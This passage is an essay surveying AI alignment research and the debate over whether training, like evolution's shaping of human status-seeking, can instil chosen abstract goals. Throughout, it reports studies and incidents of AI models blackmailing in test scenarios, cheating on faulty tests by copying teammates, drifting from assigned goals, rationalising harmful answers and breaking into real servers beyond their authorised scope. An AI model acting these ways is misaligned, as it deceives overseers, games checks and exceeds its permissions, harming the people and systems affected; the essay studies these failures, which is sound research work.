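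According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. The newer models' results are weaker evidence than the experiment with advice, because Anthropic published the blackmail scenario in 2025 and their pre-training data may have included descriptions of it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described other failures by leading models in several tests, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

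What a model learns from examples can also depend on the documents it was trained on beforehand. A model trained to recommend cheddar over brie might learn to favour cheddar, mild cheeses or American products. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were supposed to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. This is a promising way to choose among concepts that fit the examples equally well, and there is no comparable method for maze agents.

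Other researchers train a whole character. *Open Character Training* (2025) published a method for this and used it to train 11 characters in each of three small models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is rather than giving it rules for particular situations, but its results were weaker with Qwen than with Gemma. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trains models on one value at a time and measures how much this changes their other values, aiming to predict such effects before training.

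*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether a principle survives when later rewards oppose it. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on a test, prefer six named cheeses and favour America. The last two made it easy to check whether the training had worked, because the original model rarely made those choices and the trained models nearly always did. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request was disguised as a mathematics problem.

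After 60 steps of this training, the original model answered 82 per cent of new disguised requests harmfully, up from 8 per cent. The models with a trained character reached 60 per cent in the same number of steps, and after 120 steps they were nearly as bad as the original. Khursheed and colleagues also tried rewarding obedience to the five rules on other prompts at the same time, but harmful answers still reached 65 per cent. A model that had learned only the other rules was slowed about as much, so the rule against harm contributed little to the slower start.

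The trained models kept something of their rules. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, they argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After training with the same rewards, the original model did this for only 34 per cent of its harmful answers. People who break a promise often do the same, keeping the principle by finding an exception. The written reasoning may not have caused the answers, but it seems clear that a model can represent a rule, mention it and still pursue whatever its most recent training rewarded.

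Khursheed and colleagues found that including a reason for the rules in the model's principles made little difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' result, because the two experiments tested different things. Reasons may help a model apply a principle in an unfamiliar situation without helping it keep the principle when it is rewarded for breaking it. Khursheed and colleagues also gave the model a rather strange reason, that it shouldn't cause harm because America needs the world to trust its AI.

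### Keeping to an assigned goal

Users also give models goals in writing, such as "maximise the fund's profits". An agent may then work for hours and gradually abandon its instructions, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents trade stocks in simulations with more than 100,000 tokens of accumulated text. All of them drifted to some extent, apparently because they increasingly copied patterns in their own earlier actions.

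Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025. Each agent had to pursue profit while messages from colleagues and the news urged it to reduce emissions. The measure of drift was

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T,

where S is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total. An agent with 80 per cent of its money in the right stocks has a drift of 0.2. Apart from small fluctuations, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini had zero drift over 30 steps.

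But the newer models were less reliable when they took over an account that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from the right goal. Two, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally continued in the wrong direction. Others recognised the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In a related test, agents had instructions to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to pursuing profit. After the switch, many put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they already held. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient.

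An assigned goal can be replaced by changing a sentence in the instructions. A model that pursues whatever goal it is assigned is like an accountant who works equally hard for successive clients without having a drive aimed at any one client's profits. If a model has a lasting motivation here, it is probably closer to "follow the instructions" or "do what somebody in this position would do". The inherited drift supports the second description for some models, since a record of somebody else's trades was enough to make them depart from their instructions.

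### Cheating among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. In a version where agents could see their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated when that work included a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when they saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

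The cheating carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70 per cent cheated on a second one where there was no teammate's work to copy, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. But the agents may not have acquired a new goal, such as passing the tests by any means. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent, not much above 32. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where nobody's work was marked as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

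No training took place in these experiments, so the networks didn't change. The tendency to cheat depended mostly on the conversation so far. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a method that works. Marking the same cheat as rejected made agents much less likely to copy it, which supports the permission explanation. Most still copied it, though, which supports the idea that they also learn a method from it. Neither explanation requires the agent to have wanted to cheat before it saw the example, or to still want to in its next conversation.

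### What incidents can't tell us

Models have also broken rules outside experiments. Khursheed and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet, and the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

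Such incidents matter because real systems were at risk, but nobody can tell from one transcript what goal the agents had, just as nobody can tell what a frog is after by watching it catch a fly. The OpenAI agents might have been trying to finish their task, get a high score or behave like the persistent hackers they had read about, and all three goals would lead to the same attack. To find out which it was, an investigator would have to rerun the situation with one thing changed, for example by making it clear to the agents that the attack would earn no score.

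An incident may also result from a false belief rather than a bad goal. In one case Khursheed and colleagues describe, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. If it really believed that, it may have been pursuing the goal its developers intended in a situation it misunderstood. If it adopted the belief because it wanted to continue, the case is closer to the shiv example. Investigators also search for transcripts in which something went wrong, so the incidents are weak evidence of what models usually pursue.

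### Is the model only playing a role?

Many people would object that a language model has no goals and only continues the story that the prompt begins, drawing on the many stories about villains and rebellious machines in its training data. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail gives this objection some support. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. A "bad boy" persona even appeared in the reasoning of some of the models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad answers.

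Much of the objection is right. It explains why a fishing trip or a request for Python can make a model play a different character, and why one feature from fiction affects answers about both medicine and money. We shouldn't infer a lasting desire for power from a model's lines in a fictional company, just as we wouldn't infer that an actor who plays Macbeth wants to be king of Scotland.

When an agent with access to real servers plays a hacker, it breaks into them, whereas an actor playing Macbeth stops when the play ends and never stabs anyone. If motivation means whatever makes some outcomes attractive and so steers behaviour, a role that selects actions and adjusts them to new information is a motivation for as long as it lasts. None of these experiments tests whether the model also feels or wants anything in the way a person does.

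So it is more useful to ask how long a role lasts and what changes it. In Vaid's experiments, the extra cheating that followed an accepted cheat mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over, which fits a temporary role. The behaviour of the late copy of o3 is harder to explain that way. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations, while its responsiveness to other authorities changed comparatively little. Even if the model was playing the role of one that wants a high score, that role would be hard to distinguish from a goal if training had built it into the network, if it appeared without any request, and if it redirected behaviour whenever the route to a high score changed.

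### Abstract goals and intended goals

Language models can learn aims that are abstract enough to matter for Tyre's claim. The late copy of o3 followed the grader's supposed preferences in choices as different as keeping promises and punctuating code, and Sheshadri and colleagues' model exploited quirks that its training pairs had left out. These aims are much more abstract than a preference for red crosses. Not all training produces them, though. One method produced only the habits it had demonstrated, and some broad tendencies depend on a word like "fishing". The models also had ample opportunity to learn about the target in these results, the grader's approval.

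A model can learn an abstract aim that its developers didn't intend. OpenAI did not want a model that would break a promise because a grader might like it. That aim was worse for being abstract, because it adapted to new situations, whereas a model that repeated a few tricks would have failed harmlessly where they didn't apply. The evidence that intended aims hold in new situations is weaker. Advice about other people's dilemmas reduced blackmail, but 120 steps of rewarding the opposite behavior nearly cancelled a trained rule against harm.

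Good behaviour on unfamiliar tests is also usually more ambiguous than bad behaviour. A model that is honest in every test may be aiming at honesty, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty. Similarly, a person who is generous only when others can see looks generous to them, and they can learn more about her by watching what she does when generosity is unfashionable. The equivalent test for a model trained on written principles would be to convince it that graders now reward dishonesty while its developers still want the truth, and see whether it follows the graders or the developers.

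## How much can the human case tell us about trained AI systems?

AI developers usually decide what they want a model to pursue before they train it. Nobody decided that humans should pursue status, and several commenters on Tyre's essay thought this difference was reason enough not to draw hope from the human case.

### Nobody chose status

Suppose an agent happens to start wanting paperclips, and further training makes it better at getting them. One commenter pointed out that this would be a success for the developers only if they had chosen paperclips in advance. Another expected the goals of any system that had reflected on what it wanted to show some stable patterns, and thought the hard part was choosing those patterns.

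This objection holds even if researchers define status before they look for it. If a training process gave each agent one of 100 abstract goals at random, and that goal survived any change of environment, the process would always produce a robust abstract goal. But a developer who wanted a particular goal would get it only 1 per cent of the time.

Selection presumably favoured the desire for status, so people did not come to want it by chance. That makes the comparison less encouraging, because a developer in the same position would have rewarded one thing and got an agent that pursued another, which had only helped it earn the reward.

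Tyre agreed that an AI system robustly aligned with a proxy would be a failure, but his restated claim is about what is possible, not how easy it is. That claim is a good reply to anyone who thinks a motivation can't attach to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. A reviewer of *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* accepted the point, but called it "a small piece of evidence against one of many reasons" to expect disaster.

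One commenter was much more hopeful, arguing that if love and altruism also survived the move to modern life, then evolution gave people lasting goals despite being far less intelligent than they are. People should therefore be able to give lasting goals to AI systems more intelligent than themselves. But human overseers would have to make those systems pursue goals specified in advance, which evolution never had to do.

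### What developers can do that evolution couldn't

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection could add only a handful of bits in each generation. Choosing the best half of a group conveys one bit, and choosing the best one in 32 conveys five. At five bits per 20-year generation, selection would add about 30 kilobytes in a million years. By contrast, the language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, which take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions, then adjusts all the weights.

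Genes influence a motive only through the learning process they build, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this difference makes the results of training more predictable than those of evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the same difference makes honesty and friendship less likely in AI systems. Our ancestors needed to look friendly, and their genes could not hold complete instructions for faking it, so real friendliness was a simple solution. A large network can learn what to say in a vast number of situations without any general concern for people.

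Their argument also applies to status. Genes could not list everything that would earn respect in every society, and a general drive took less genetic information, but a large network can memorise what graders liked in millions of cases. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent, like evolution, has some bias towards simple solutions, and models have learned both general aims and separate habits, depending on the training. Greater capacity therefore makes it easier to train a model to behave as intended, but does not necessarily make it easier to give the model the intended goal.

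Feedback is also far more frequent in training than in evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain makes at least two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution takes one step in that time. Developers can score every answer a model gives and penalise a lie immediately. Frequent feedback makes an intended goal easier to instil if the scores reward that goal, but it will teach flattery just as efficiently if graders prefer flattery.

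Developers can also test a system and retrain it when it fails, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this will be enough for very capable systems. They argue that engineers have to correct a system's goals while it is too weak to resist, and that their methods must then work the first time on a system that could defeat the engineers.

Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be many intermediate stages, in which AI systems are like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, likewise expects systems to become more intelligent gradually while developers keep training them, so no single change need be drastic. But he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving the problem, so commercial failures won't force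 them to solve it in time. Being able to retrain a system makes it easier to instil an intended goal, provided that mistakes become visible while developers can still correct them.

The remaining difference is that language models learn many human concepts before developers train them to pursue goals. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape a model's motives, though he accepts that a model can understand a concept without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, for example, that an AI system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

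A commenter pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness but did have the concept of a grandchild, and that wanting as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been close to wanting genetic fitness. Yet he found the thought of 100 grandchildren worse than the thought of two. So having a useful concept is not enough to make it a goal. AI developers are better placed than evolution was, because genes had no direct access to the concept, while gradient descent can strengthen whatever connections use it. But it can do so only if pursuing that concept scores better than pursuing the alternatives.

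### Evolution or a single lifetime?

Pope's essay responds to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept its goals in line stop working. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew explosively while human genes hardly changed. Pope attributes that growth to culture. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, but humans began to pass on some of what they learned. He calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived. AI developers cannot get a similar speedup by saving learning that was being lost, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

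Pope also denies that modern people are an example of a trained system in a new environment. A person who grows up in a city learns there, from her brain's own rewards, rather than being trained by evolution among hunter-gatherers and then moved. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are different "training runs" of the same learning system, so differences between their behaviour are weak evidence of what an AI system will do in new conditions once its training is finished.

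If Pope is right, the argument from status is much weaker too. A woman who has used online forums since childhood learned to value votes in the environment where she now pursues them, so her motivation did not have to persist through the invention of the internet. A man who emigrates at 40 to a country with different standards of respect would be a closer parallel to a trained system in a new environment, although he would keep learning after he arrived, which many AI systems do not do.

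Pope argues that developers can learn little from evolution, which he compares to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. When its cars explode, other manufacturers learn nothing about their own. The comparison works only if we know that the landmines caused every explosion. In the CoinRun experiment, training adjusted the agent's network directly, with no genome in between, and the agent still pursued the wrong goal. Evolution's indirect method therefore can't be the only cause of such failures.

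Barnett and colleagues agree with Pope that learning within a lifetime is a closer comparison. In their example, a person who grows up where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. But many children learn to obey a rule only when adults are watching. Parents also can't choose what a child's brain finds rewarding. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* observes that cruelty, cheating and lying can all feel good to people, whereas developers decide what to reward. Pope says in a footnote that a human lifetime isn't very informative about AI, only more informative than evolution.

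Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that developers might well use an automated search to choose some settings of a learning algorithm, but that they would still have designed most of it and would understand it, so their role would be quite different from evolution's.

Byrnes reviewed the dispute over the sharp left turn in 2025 and found some truth on both sides. Judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about, so a system's values may already apply to things it can't yet do. But a system that keeps learning may also discover new options, as people discovered contraception, and its old motives may then produce outcomes that nobody intended. The second point matters most for AI systems that learn and invent on their own for long periods. Pope accepts that systems that refine their own training data could drift away from human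 values, but he considers the risk manageable because training a model on an action mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances.

### Breeding for a chosen trait

Christiano calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers to compare training with animal breeding. If somebody bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have these traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the most intelligent of these friendly humans carefully managed the breeding, he thinks it might keep working far beyond present human abilities.

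*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* supports its analogy with the example of dogs, many breeds of which hardly ever attack people unprompted. A cleaner test began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding farmed foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the share of pups that eagerly sought human contact had risen from 18 per cent in the tenth generation to 35 per cent in the twentieth, and was 70 to 80 per cent by the time she wrote.

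Breeders chose tameness as a target in advance, which nobody did with status, so the objection to Tyre's argument doesn't apply to the foxes. But their tameness is a reaction to people nearby, and it doesn't show that a fox cares what happens to those people. The essay on breeding describes a similar problem with dogs, where a superintelligent dog might replace humans with better owners who played with it more. The foxes are therefore evidence that a breeder can instil a chosen trait, and status may be evidence that evolution can instil an abstract goal. Developers need to instil a goal that is both chosen and abstract, and neither case shows that this is possible.

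A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares objected that selection controls only the traits it tests. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, and breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. An AI system that passes every test might likewise have traits nobody thought to test for. A critic replied that networks tend to learn fairly simple rules, which limits how untested traits can vary, and that developers can supply billions of examples, while breeders have to wait for useful mutations. Both thought that nobody yet knows which examples would produce the intended goal. That problem seems more serious than any difference between breeding and training.

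### Evidence from the systems themselves

Some critics would drop these comparisons altogether. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) likens them to estimating a war's casualties from the average for past wars, which is reasonable before the war begins but worse than even poor battlefield reports once it is under way. Similarly, evolution may have been a useful guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a system and observe what it pursues. The essay accepts only a very weak conclusion from the human case, that a selection process can produce a creature whose goals differ from what the process favoured.

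Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no such observations. Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts that a mature AI system's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike ours. Its online supplement lists incidents of blackmail, cheating and flattery as support, but Barnett and colleagues reply that humans commonly do all of these things. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in biscuits of planning to poison everybody.

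The biscuit example is unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, since nobody trained the colleague to bring biscuits by correcting her thousands of times. They are right that friendly conversation reveals little, but experiments that change what a model believes about its grader can distinguish goals that look the same there. Carlsmith adds that anyone who draws conclusions from a model's bad behaviour in new situations should also draw them from its good behaviour. He still finds it plausible that current models have strange motives, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems more intelligent than people.

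In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the character Simplicia objects that developers constantly train systems for specific tasks and get systems that perform them. This is true, but the CoinRun agent also performed its task throughout training while learning the wrong goal.

The best argument for comparing AI training with evolution is that direct evidence covers only existing AI systems. Some failures may appear only when a system is capable enough to find options its developers never considered, and human history contains examples of this kind of failure. Researchers can use these examples to decide what to test, such as whether a model's goals still hold when it discovers a new way to satisfy them, but not to predict the results.

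### How much one success counts

Status provides little evidence about how hard it is to instil an abstract goal, even through evolution, because Tyre chose it after it appeared to have succeeded. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose that selection favoured 20 abstract targets during human evolution. Each target had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a lasting goal if abstract goals are easy to instil, and a 5 per cent chance if they are hard.

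If Tyre had named status in advance, its success would be ten times as likely on the easy view as on the hard one. But he would have noticed whichever target succeeded. If abstract goals are hard to instil, the chance of at least one success among 20 independent targets is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

compared with almost 1 if they are easy. The success therefore favours the easy view by a factor of only about 1.6. Somebody who began with even odds should move to about 61 per cent, whereas a target named in advance would have moved her to 91 per cent.

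Pessimists who cite genetic fitness have a similar problem, since they chose a goal that evolution is famous for failing to instill. Fitness was also an unusually hard target, because the brain had neither a concept of it nor an inborn signal for it. If people do want respect itself, the example of status supports the claim that a selection process can produce an abstract goal. But it is very weak evidence about how often evolution does so, and it can't be used to estimate how often developers would get the goal they chose.
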